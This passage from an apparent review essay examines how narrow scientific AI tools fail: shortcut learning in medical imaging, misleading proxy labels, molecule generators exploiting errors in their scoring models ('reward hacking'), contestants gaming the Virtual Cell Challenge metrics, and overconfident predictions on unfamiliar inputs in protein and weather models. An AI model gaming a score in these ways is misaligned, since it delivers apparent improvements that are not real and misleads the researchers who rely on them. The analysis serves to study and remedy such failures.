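For a 2024 study, researchers trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans, which no X-ray should reveal. The X-rays came from a large American osteoarthritis project. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the models predicted both with surprising accuracy and could also learn to predict the year of the X-ray.

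The researchers point to differences between clinics and their equipment. If people near one clinic drink less beer than people near another, a model that can recognise each clinic's X-ray machine will predict beer drinking better than chance. Nobody expects a knee X-ray to show whether a patient drinks beer, so readers can tell that the model used a shortcut. If the model predicted something more plausible, such as a patient's future risk of heart disease, readers could mistake the same shortcut for a discovery. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, says that the burden of proof "just goes way up" when people use these models to find new patterns in medicine.

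### How common the problem still is

Reviews suggest that many researchers still do not check for confounders, factors associated with both the image and the diagnosis. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) examined 44 studies. In 35 of them, the researchers did not adjust for factors such as age, sex or scanner type. If the patients with Alzheimer's disease are older than the healthy volunteers, a model can score well by estimating age. Only seven studies included external validation, and only two of those also controlled for confounders and properly separated training patients from test patients.

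Forty of the 44 studies appeared between 2020 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about the newest work. Young and colleagues report that the share of studies at high risk of leakage fell from two thirds in 2016–2019 to under a tenth in 2022–2023, although the earlier figure rests on only three studies. The share with external validation stayed between 15% and 20% throughout.

Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *Accuracy of Deep Learning in Detecting Cerebral Microbleeds* reviews 42 studies of models that look for tiny bleeds in the brain, all of which compared a group of patients with a separate control group. The two groups may have been scanned on different machines or with different settings, which would give a model an easy way to tell them apart, though the review does not show that any model did this. *Label leakage through file headers* audited public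 collections of breast X-rays and found three that failed at least one check for such confounders. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* found signs of shortcut learning in a large model that combines medical images with text. Its evidence comes from datasets with known labelling errors, but it gives no reason to think that larger models avoid the problem by themselves.

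### When the label is the wrong target

Unlike a shortcut, which is a bad way of predicting the label, a proxy is a label that can mislead even when the model predicts it perfectly. This happened with software that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from specialised nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

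The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasonable assumption that care for sicker people costs more. But spending is also higher for people who can get care more easily. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, even though the software didn't use race as an input.

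Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients at the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with a different measure, the patients' illnesses. External validation against the same label, cost, would not have exposed it. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, and another hospital would probably have found its cost forecasts accurate too. Epic's use of billing codes for sepsis had a similar weakness.

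The researchers and the software's developer largely corrected the problem by replacing cost with a label that combined cost and health. In the developer's data on about 3.7 million patients, Black patients under the old label had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is an improvement in the scores and does not show that any patient became healthier. A count of diagnosed illnesses is also only a proxy for health, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses.

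### Searching for a high score

A model that reads X-rays scores whatever images a hospital sends it, but a drug-design program can also choose what to score. A molecule generator proposes candidates, a second model predicts how good each one is, and the search continues from those with the highest predictions. Each prediction is the sum of the molecule's true quality *s* and an error *e*, so the search finds molecules with large positive errors as well as good ones.

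If quality and error vary independently and both follow a bell curve, the expected share of an apparent improvement that is real equals

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where *σ<sub>s</sub>* and *σ<sub>e</sub>* are the standard deviations of quality and error. When they are equal, half of the improvement is real. When the errors are three times as large, only a tenth is. Errors usually grow as molecules become less like those the scoring model learned from, so a search that wanders into unfamiliar chemistry can produce excellent predictions for poor molecules.

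In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) showed that a molecule generator was partly fitting peculiarities of the scoring model that guided it and of that model's data. They trained one scoring model to guide the search and two others to check the results. One checking model was trained on the same data as the guiding model but with a different random seed, and the other was trained on different data about the same biological activity. As the search went on, the guiding score kept rising while the checking scores fell behind.

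One benchmark rewards generators for producing new and realistic molecules. A trivial program that took known molecules and inserted one carbon atom into each got nearly perfect scores on most of the benchmark's measures.

In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022), Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto disputed this diagnosis. They blamed the scoring models rather than the search, and showed that with more suitable scoring models, the generated molecules did well on both the guiding and checking scores. This agrees with the formula, in which a smaller error leaves less for the search to exploit. The remedy is less helpful in a new area of chemistry, where there may be too few measurements to train a good scoring model.

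Another remedy is to limit the search. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) use "reward hacking", a common name for specification gaming, to describe cases where a scoring model fails on molecules very different from its training data. Their method, DyRAMO, rewards a molecule only if it is similar enough to the training molecules of every scoring model involved. It then adjusts the required similarity for each property, looking for limits that are strict but still leave promising molecules to find.

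The team tried DyRAMO on a search for cancer drugs that would also be stable in the body and pass through cell membranes. The molecules it designed had high predicted values and high estimated reliability, and one was a drug already on the market, which is a good sign. However, the limit makes the generator less likely to find a new kind of drug, because it must stay close to familiar molecules.

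### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, ran a contest in 2025 to predict how human stem cells respond when researchers turn down one of their genes. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted results, and the winner received $100,000. The score combined three measures:

- The error measure was the average distance between the predicted and actual activity of each gene.
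- The discrimination measure rewarded a prediction that was closer to the true effect of turning down that gene than to the effects of turning down others.
- The overlap measure rewarded a team for identifying which genes had become more or less active.

The organisers compared each result with a simple baseline that predicted the same average effect every time. A team that did worse than the baseline on a measure scored zero for it, not a negative mark. Almost every team did worse on error, so making the error larger did not lower their scores. In *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, the contestant nathanlapierre731428 points out that the winning entry's error was more than 37 times the baseline's, and was still the lowest in the top ten. If the organisers had allowed negative marks for error, all of the top 50 would have had negative overall scores.

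Teams could then improve their discrimination scores by exaggerating their predictions. Suppose turning down gene A raises another gene's activity by 4 units, while turning down gene B raises it by 1. If a model predicts 2 for gene A, the prediction counts as a failure because it is closer to B's effect than to A's. Multiplying the prediction by ten gives 20, which is 16 away from A's effect and 19 away from B's. It now counts as a success, although its error has grown from 2 to 16.

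Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, worked out what happens with thousands of genes. As the multiplier grows, the ranking comes to depend on

$$\sum_j \operatorname{sign}(\hat\Delta_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_j)\,|\Delta_j|$$

where *Δ<sub>j</sub>* is the true change in gene *j* and the hat marks the prediction. The size of the predicted change drops out, and what matters is whether its direction is right, especially for the genes that change most.

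Liu and colleagues were on the third-placed team, which had scaled its own predictions. They argue that this is not "hacking" because it follows from how the contest measured distance. Their results partly support this. When they used measurements from another type of cell as predictions, the discrimination score was only slightly above 0.5, the level of guessing. The same predictions scored nearly 0.8 with a measure that ignores size. Exaggeration can therefore bring out real information about direction, but it also makes the predicted gene activity very unrealistic.

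Some teams used a cruder trick to raise their score on the overlap measure. They submitted untreated cells as raw counts and treated cells as logarithms of counts. The mismatch made almost every gene seem to have changed, especially genes that are normally very active. These genes often do change, so the score went up even though the submissions captured no new biology.

The organisers blocked that trick, but *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, by the student claudiachu99, describes another with the same effect. The entry set the activity of the untreated cells close to zero and predicted the same average cell for every gene, so it contained no information about what any particular gene does. It scored 10.19 on the contest's training data, whereas an earlier attempt that estimated how many genes would change had scored 5.3 on the validation data.

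The people in this contest gamed the score by studying the rules, working out which changes would raise it and making them. Some did so openly, and two leading entries were called "Leaderboard Hacker" and "Hackathon Champion". The contest is good evidence that a precise score can be a bad target, but it doesn't show that narrow tools exploit loopholes on their own. The molecule generators are more relevant to that question because their search found the weak spots without anyone intending it.

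The Arc Institute decided that changing the rules midway would be unfair, and added a separate $100,000 prize based on seven measures. It says the leading teams still needed real biological signal to do well, but acknowledges that the models did not consistently beat simple baselines on all measures. It reports significant improvement in discrimination and in identifying changed genes. Teams could raise both of these measures artificially, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from real biological signal.

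Liu and colleagues suggest scoring only the direction of each prediction, or rescaling every prediction to the size of the true effect before scoring it. Either change would stop teams from raising their scores by exaggerating the effects they predict.

Scores in this field can be too high even when nobody is gaming them. Researchers usually calculate the predicted and true effects by subtracting the same average of untreated cells. Any random error in that average appears in both effects and makes them look related. If the predicted, treated and untreated averages are independent and equally noisy, the two effects have a correlation of 0.5 even when the prediction contains no information. *Spurious correlation inflates performance in single-cell perturbation prediction*, a 2026 preprint, removes the bias by using separate groups of untreated cells for the two subtractions. In its reanalysis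 of published datasets, much of the apparent success disappeared.

### How well the remedies work

Defenders of narrow tools can fairly call all of these ordinary errors with known remedies. A better label removed most of the bias in the health-cost software, and limiting the search for molecules or improving the models that score them also helps, though shortcuts have been harder to fix.

External validation is the standard check, and it exposed weaknesses in both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 models, but it can't detect a shortcut that works everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray at new hospitals too, so some of the performance that held up in external tests may have come from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a model detects a collapsed lung by looking for the easily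 visible chest tube used to treat it. Such a model could do well on every hospital's records and still miss untreated patients, who need it most.

Balancing the data can remove a shortcut. When Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals almost disappeared, but they knew which factor to balance. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that more data does not necessarily help, whereas more accurately labelled and less biased data can. According to *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, which concerns scanners that combine light and ultrasound, data from many devices should likewise help only if each device is well represented among both the ill and the healthy. If all the positive cases come from one source, as they did for COVID-19, this kind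 of balancing is impossible. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the Allen School that statistical corrections for milder confounding also fail in that situation.

Developers can instead try to remove the misleading cues from the images. The knee researchers tried this, with only marginal success. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when they prevented a model from learning one cue, it learned another that it had not previously used.

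DeGrave and colleagues recommend explanation methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. These methods revealed the markers on the COVID-19 images, but they work less well when the shortcut lies in the same place as the disease. *Mask of Truth* tested models by covering up parts of medical images. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the accuracy figures gave no sign of a shortcut, and an explanation map could highlight the right region even if the model was using the wrong feature within it. Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026), in *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, add that such a map does not prove the model relied on the region it highlights. Few researchers compare their maps with the known pattern of the disease. Young and colleagues found eight Alzheimer's studies that used the most common kind of map, and only one made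 this comparison.

Automatic detectors have similar limits. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combined many of them into one tool and tested 12 on artificial data in which they had planted shortcuts of known strength. Three of the 12 reported a shortcut every time, even when the data contained none. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms but missed the weakest shortcuts, which only five detectors flagged. The team also found traces of patients' sex, age and race in every chest X-ray model it examined. These traces show that the information is available to the models, but further tests are needed to tell whether their diagnoses depend on it.

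## Whether confidence falls when inputs are unfamiliar

Shortcuts and poor labels would do less harm if a tool's confidence dropped whenever its answer was likely to be wrong. Karnofsky's harmless tool relies on something like this, because its user decides what to do by looking at the score beside each option. Many scientific tools attach a confidence score to their output, but developers fit that score to familiar data, so it may not mean the same thing for an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those in the training data. The most detailed tests of this come from structural biology and weather forecasting, and their results are mixed.

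### How a confidence score can stay high

The simplest case is a logistic regression with one input. Suppose *x* measures how far a blood result lies above the cut-off between healthy and ill, and training has produced the formula

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

In the training data, *x* never went above 3. The model gives an 88% probability of illness when *x* is 1, and 99.8% when it is 3. If a faulty instrument reports a value of 10, the probability rises to 99.9999998%. The model is most confident where it had no data, because its formula measures distance from the cut-off and ignores how many similar patients were in the training data.

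Larger models often have a separate part that estimates confidence. Developers train it by comparing the model's predictions with known answers, so its score is roughly

$$c(x)\approx \Pr\nolimits_{\text{training}}\big(\text{correct}\mid \phi(x)\big)$$

Here *φ*(*x*) is the set of features the network extracts from the input *x*, and the score estimates how often predictions with those features were correct in training. The score can be well calibrated on familiar data and still be misleading on unfamiliar data. If a new input differs from familiar ones in a way the features don't capture, the score can't reflect the difference. Even if the features do change, they may no longer predict correctness as they did in training.

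AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test), is the model's forecast of the grade its predicted structure would receive on a test called LDDT. The test compares a predicted structure with one from an experiment. In its standard form, it finds the share of distances between neighbouring atoms that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, then averages the four shares. (An angstrom, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of a small atom.) For example, shares of 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% give a grade of 82.5 out of 100. During training, the developers have the experimental structure, so they can compute the grade and train the model to predict it. The model can then forecast the grade for a new protein that has no experimental structure.

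Biologists generally treat a pLDDT above 70 as high confidence and one above 90 as very high. Co-folding models also give a pLDDT to each atom of a small molecule, though its exact meaning there is less settled. The score concerns the geometry of the predicted complex and does not estimate whether the molecule would bind to the protein.

### Binding sites that no longer bind

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, gave co-folding models inputs for which basic chemistry demands a different answer. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that helps control cell division, and ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP carries a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in a pocket of CDK2 hold it in place. The team changed the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, purely on paper, and asked the models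 to predict the complex again. They did this in three ways:

- Removal replaced each amino acid with glycine, the smallest one, which left the pocket almost bare.
- Packing replaced each with phenylalanine, which is bulky and water-repelling, so that the pocket filled up.
- Inversion replaced each with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

All four models in the study placed ATP in its pocket in the intact enzyme, and AlphaFold 3 came within 0.2 Å of the experimental position. After removal, all four still placed it there in much the same way. After packing, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom kept ATP entirely inside a pocket that should have had no room for it, and some predicted structures had overlapping atoms. Inversion also barely changed ATP's position.

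The removal test is weaker evidence against the tool than it appears. The team also ran physics simulations to find out how much of the time ATP would stay bound.

| Version of CDK2 | Share of time bound in simulation |
|---|---|
| Intact | 61% |
| Removal | 42% |
| Packing | 0% |
| Inversion | 0% |

A model that leaves ATP in the bare pocket may be partly right, since ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone. Leaving ATP in the packed or inverted pocket is a much clearer failure.

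CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the team repeated the tests on MEK1, another enzyme, with a drug-like molecule. That complex was not in the training data, but three of the four models again placed the molecule in almost the same position every time.

The largest test ran AlphaFold 3 on the 285 complexes in a 2016 benchmark that developers use for drug-binding models. Among predictions with confidence above 80, 78% placed the molecule within 2 Å of its experimental position when the protein was intact, and between 42% and 52% still did when it was disrupted, depending on the type of disruption. AlphaFold 3 responded to the changes, but a user who kept only its confident predictions would have gained little protection. The team ran simulations on only a few systems, so nobody knows exactly how many of the 285 molecules would have come loose.

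Masters and colleagues think the models' inputs are the cause. Most co-folding models search for related proteins and known structures and use them as part of the input. CDK2 has about 300 amino acids, so changing 11 of them alters less than 4% of the chain, and the search will very likely return the same relatives. The confidence score is then based on much of the same input as before.

The models did respond to some chemical changes. When the team attached more and more methyl groups to a sugar, which weakens its binding to an enzyme, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of the enzyme's pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first group, which the team counts as the expected response. But in the team's own simulations, the sugar with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time and only the second group dislodged it, so by that measure Chai-1 moved it out too early.

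### Accuracy falls with distance

Drug designers are more likely to ask about a real complex that resembles nothing in the training data than about a protein with its pocket filled in. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how accuracy depends on similarity to the training data. They collected 2,600 complexes that became public after the models' training data ended in September 2021. For each one, they searched the training data for the complex with the most similar pocket and with a molecule of similar shape and chemistry in a similar position.

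All four models tested predicted complexes correctly less often the less those complexes resembled anything in the training data. The unfamiliar complexes were not harder in themselves, since a physics-based program given the true shape of the protein did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar ones. On the most familiar complexes, a crude method that copied the molecule's position from the nearest training example did almost as well as AlphaFold 3. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more database entries than its predecessor but was no better on unfamiliar complexes. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* likewise found that co-folding models generally beat older methods but struggle when a molecule binds in a new way.

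Škrinjar and colleagues found that models were less accurate on unfamiliar complexes, but that how well their confidence scores separated correct from incorrect predictions did not depend on familiarity. They used ipTM, a score for how well a model has placed the parts of a complex relative to one another. At each level of familiarity, they took 250 correct and 250 incorrect predictions and checked how often a threshold on the score would sort them correctly. It sorted 70% to 90% correctly for Boltz-1 and less than 75% for the other models, compared with 50% for guessing.

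This is less reassuring in practice, because real collections of predictions are not half right and half wrong. As with sepsis alarms, the same threshold is less reliable where the cases it is meant to detect are rarer. Suppose it accepts 75% of correct predictions and rejects 75% of incorrect ones. If 80% of predictions on familiar complexes are correct, the threshold accepts 65% of them, and 92% of those are correct. If only 20% of predictions on unfamiliar complexes are correct, it accepts 35%, and just 43% of those are correct. Confidence is lower on the unfamiliar complexes, since fewer predictions pass, but not low enough to keep most of the accepted predictions from being wrong.

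### Nearly 500 unpublished structures

The strongest evidence in favour of co-folding models comes from a drug project against Mac1, a part of the virus that causes COVID-19. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) reports how well the models predicted the structures of small molecules bound to Mac1. The researchers had kept back 551 of these structures, so no model could have trained on them, and 489 were clear enough to use as a test. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the molecules correctly, to within 2 Å. Boltz-2 placed 53% correctly, and DOCK3.7, a traditional program that searches for the best fit between a molecule and a fixed protein, placed 40%.

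Confidence carried real information too. AlphaFold 3's pLDDT for the small molecule separated correct from incorrect placements with an AUROC of about 0.76.

The models did much worse on the protein itself. In 20 structures a loop of Mac1 had swung open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of them. It identified 4 of the 19 structures in which the protein's backbone was twisted, and predicted a twist in 8 others where there was none. Contact between neighbouring molecules in the crystal may have helped to cause some of the open and twisted shapes. Even when the protein was wrong, the small molecule was often in the right place. In their reply to reviewers, Kim and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on familiar contacts between molecule and protein without modelling the physics of the whole complex, an interpretation they call "somewhat unsettling".

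Confidence can stay high when a model gets only the familiar part of a molecule right. Every method misplaced a molecule called AVI-4225, yet AlphaFold 3 gave it a confidence score (pLDDT) of 86.4 out of 100. The models predicted the contacts of its purine, a ring-shaped group that also occurs in ATP, well, but they got the long, flexible rest of the molecule wrong.

In drug discovery, chemists usually don't know yet which molecules bind. Kim and colleagues also checked whether each score could separate binders from non-binders, using molecules that laboratories had already tested against three other proteins.

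| Protein | AUROC of AlphaFold 3's confidence | AUROC of DOCK3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| σ<sub>2</sub> receptor | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 0.46 | about 0.71 |

The laboratories had used docking to choose most of the molecules, which gave it an advantage. Even so, AlphaFold 3's confidence performed close to chance on two of the three proteins.

The 70% figure is also limited because it comes from a single, fairly familiar protein. Up to 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 molecules were in public databases before the models' training cutoff. Drug companies often work in this situation, with many variations on known molecules, but the figure doesn't show how well the models would do on a new target.

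### Receptors from unfamiliar families

Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) covered more proteins in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. GPCRs (G protein-coupled receptors) sit in the cell membrane and are the targets of many drugs. The researchers tested a version of Boltz-1 on 253 complexes whose receptor families did not appear in the model's training data. It predicted the receptors' general shape well but placed the small molecule correctly in only 37% or 45% of cases (the paper gives both figures).

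Some of the worst errors involved molecules that bind outside the receptor's main pocket, which the model often placed in the main pocket. This error can occur even when the inputs are familiar. The blog post *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* describes it in 16 proteins whose structures, with molecules in both places, were probably all in the training data. Most known structures of those proteins have the molecule in the main pocket, and these may have outweighed the exceptions.

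On the GPCRs, however, the confidence score ipTM was below 0.80 whenever the model put such a molecule in the wrong pocket. When ipTM was above 0.95, more than 75% of placements were correct. But the receptor's pLDDT was almost no help in judging whether its predicted shape was right, perhaps because nearly all the shapes were good.

Zhang and colleagues recommend refining the predictions with physics-based software, which corrected 45 of the 84 cases where the model had found the right pocket but misplaced the molecule. Several of them work for Schrödinger, which sells the software, but their findings about confidence don't depend on it.

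### Why the protein studies disagree

The Mac1 and GPCR studies found little or no link between accuracy and similarity to the training data, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues found a strong one. The most likely reason is that the studies measured similarity differently. The Mac1 researchers compared the chemical make-up of the molecules, and the GPCR researchers compared the molecules and the receptors separately. Škrinjar and colleagues compared how a molecule sits in its pocket, and they give examples of chemically different molecules that sit in almost the same way. A new Mac1 molecule can look unfamiliar by chemical make-up even though its purine group occupies a position that many training examples share.

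The studies also tested confidence on different tasks. Every molecule in the main Mac1 test and the GPCR test binds, so the score only had to separate good placements from bad ones. But a packed pocket has no room for the molecule, and many molecules on a screening list don't bind. A co-folding model returns a complex anyway, so its confidence score rates the geometry of a complex that may not exist.

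Confidence therefore seems to fall when a familiar kind of problem gets harder, as with molecules that bind in an unusual place, but it can stay high when the input looks familiar and the answer has changed. A drug designer could meet the second situation in practice, for instance when a virus becomes resistant through a small mutation in the pocket where the drug binds.

### Weather beyond the record

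Weather models have to forecast unfamiliar conditions whenever a weather record is broken. The equations in a traditional model still apply in those conditions, but an AI model is trained on only a few decades of past weather.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, with some or all of the stronger tropical cyclones removed from the training data. They then tested these versions on storms of category 5, the highest. The version trained without any strong storms could not forecast them accurately, although it did as well as the full model on everyday weather. A version that lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin had some skill there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

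A 2026 paper by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues in *Science Advances* looked at real records of heat, cold and wind. According to *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), the paper found that three leading AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, with larger errors for larger records. It concluded that AI models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented weather.

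Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute that conclusion, because the three models each give a single forecast. Their developers trained them to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of all the ways the weather could turn out. Such a forecast will be too low on record days even if it is perfect. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The record has a 16% chance of falling. The average temperature on the days when it does fall is

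$$38+2\times\frac{\varphi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)}\approx 41\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

where *φ* and *Φ* are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The best possible single forecast is 3 °C too low on those days, and the gap would be larger for a more extreme record.

A fairer test is whether an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes, gives records the right probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to heat over land in 2022. It compares two Google DeepMind models with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with and without a standard statistical correction to that ensemble.

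| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the set | Records observed for each one expected, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The first column of figures covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. The ideal value in the last column is 1, and both AI models come close. The uncorrected physics ensemble predicted too few records, and the correction made it predict too many. On this evidence, the AI models' stated probabilities remained trustworthy for record heat, a much better result than the protein models' with disrupted pockets.

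Some of the record heat may fall within the range of WeatherNext 2's training data, which would make it less unfamiliar than the word "record" suggests. Wessel and colleagues counted any value above the 1979 to 2017 maximum as a record, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the public forecasts for 2022 was trained on data up to 2021.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, counting a value as a record if it exceeded the highest value up to 2021. All four scored 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's ensemble at forecasting heat records two days ahead. But about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage came from occasions when no record fell, because it assigned lower probabilities to records that did not happen. When a record did fall, its forecasts scored 3% worse than ECMWF's. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but people who need a warning of unprecedented heat will care more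 about how well the forecasts do when a record falls.

Evidence about the most extreme heat is very limited. Only 28 cases in the study exceeded the old record by more than two local standard deviations, and some of them probably belong to the same heatwave. The AI models predicted between 0.6 and 2.5 times as many such cases as occurred, and ECMWF's ensemble predicted about eight times as many. Results for wind were mixed, and the smallest AI model did 29% worse than ECMWF in two-day forecasts.

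The result also depends on which data the forecasts are judged against. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, the reanalysis on which developers train most AI weather models. When they used ECMWF's own estimate of the weather instead, three of the four AI models generally lost their advantage at the old heat record, though it mostly returned when temperatures exceeded the record by larger margins. Part of the AI models' advantage may therefore come from a bias they share with ERA5.

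### Hurricanes

AI models are now clearly better than physics-based ones at predicting where a tropical cyclone will go. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested several ensembles on 178 cyclones. For the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, WeatherNext 2 forecast the location better than ECMWF's ensemble about 90% of the time.

WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both tended to underestimate cyclones' peak winds in the first days of a forecast, and the spread of their ensembles was somewhat miscalibrated. ERA5, their original training data, makes cyclones too weak. Developers then trained both models further on data with stronger winds, but the forecast storms still resembled ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect a lingering influence of the original training data. An ensemble with this bias can be overconfident about a storm's winds even when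 its confidence about the path is warranted.

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Newer AI models may do better.

The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in September 2026 that Google DeepMind's model had predicted that season's storm tracks better than any other public model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It had also beaten the official track forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). Google DeepMind says the model's cyclone forecasts can give an extra day of warning. Hurricane Isaias struck the western Florida Panhandle in early October.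 The DeepMind model had predicted from the start that it would hit there, while conventional models at first had it heading for Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

These forecasts were made before the storms happened, so leakage cannot explain their accuracy. But they mostly concern tracks, and most of the storms in a season's average resemble earlier ones. Isaias was a category 2 hurricane when it reached land, well within the range of the training data. The season is strong evidence that forecasters can rely on this model for the path of an ordinary hurricane, but much weaker evidence about a storm stronger than any on record. These results also don't carry over to every AI model, as the title of another article by Lowry (2026), *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, makes clear.

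### Declining to answer

If confidence carries some information about accuracy, a tool can abstain when confidence is below a threshold and pass the case to a person or another method. On the GPCRs, accepting only predictions with an ipTM above 0.95 would have raised the share of correct placements from under half to more than three quarters and excluded every prediction that put the molecule in the wrong pocket. Up to a quarter of the accepted placements would still have been wrong.

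Users have to set the threshold separately for each model. In the tests by Škrinjar and colleagues, the best ipTM threshold was 0.75 for Chai-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.99 for Protenix. A biologist who used Chai-1's threshold for Protenix would accept far too many wrong predictions. Abstaining when confidence is low also doesn't catch errors made with high confidence, such as those involving AVI-4225 or the molecules that stayed in destroyed pockets.

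A distance check ignores the model's confidence and asks how far the new input lies from the training data. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account which measurements usually go together:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here *μ* is the average training input and *Σ* describes how the measurements vary together. Suppose two blood measurements have a correlation of 0.9. A patient who is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2. A patient who is two standard deviations above average on one and two below on the other has a distance of about 9, although neither result is unusual by itself. A tool could flag the second patient and withhold a score. The check would also catch the faulty instrument in the logistic regression example. DyRAMO, the method that keeps a molecule search close to its training data, works on a similar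 principle.

Such a check works only if its measure of distance tracks accuracy. On Mac1, similarity in chemical make-up had almost no relation to accuracy, so it would not have picked out the errors. The measure that Škrinjar and colleagues used does track accuracy, but it requires the molecule's true position, which is what the user wants to find out. Using the predicted position instead could let errors through, because a complex will look familiar and pass if the model has wrongly copied a familiar position.

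Checking how closely an input resembles the training data can also miss a small change that matters a great deal. A check that compared whole protein sequences would find CDK2 with a packed pocket more than 96% identical to an enzyme in the training data. A check can also reject inputs that the model handles well. Boltz-1 placed some molecules very accurately on GPCRs when both molecule and receptor were unlike anything in its training data, and a strict distance check would have rejected those predictions.

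In weather forecasting, a storm that will break records in five days can begin as an unremarkable patch of low pressure, so a check on today's atmosphere may find nothing unusual. In medicine, the meaning of an input can change even when the input looks the same. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics to every patient before surgery, an antibiotic order no longer suggests an infection, but each record still looks like thousands of earlier ones.

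Comparing several models helps only if they make different mistakes. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 usually went wrong on the same Mac1 molecules, with a correlation of 0.72 between their errors, compared with 0.45 for AlphaFold 3 and docking. A physics-based method is therefore a more useful check on a co-folding model than another co-folding model. Masters and colleagues recommend simulations for important decisions, along with quick checks for overlapping atoms. These checks catch impossible structures but not plausible wrong ones. A revised version of Boltz-1 that steers predictions away from overlapping atoms produced far more physically valid structures, but was no better at placing molecules in unfamiliar complexes.

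## How much harm tools without goals make possible

Abstaining, external validation and better labels protect people from a tool's errors. Misuse is a different problem, because the tool works as designed and the harm comes from what its user is trying to do. A tool's misuse potential is how much it could help someone cause harm this way. It often rises with accuracy, so work that makes a tool more trustworthy can also make it more dangerous.

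### When accuracy adds to the risk

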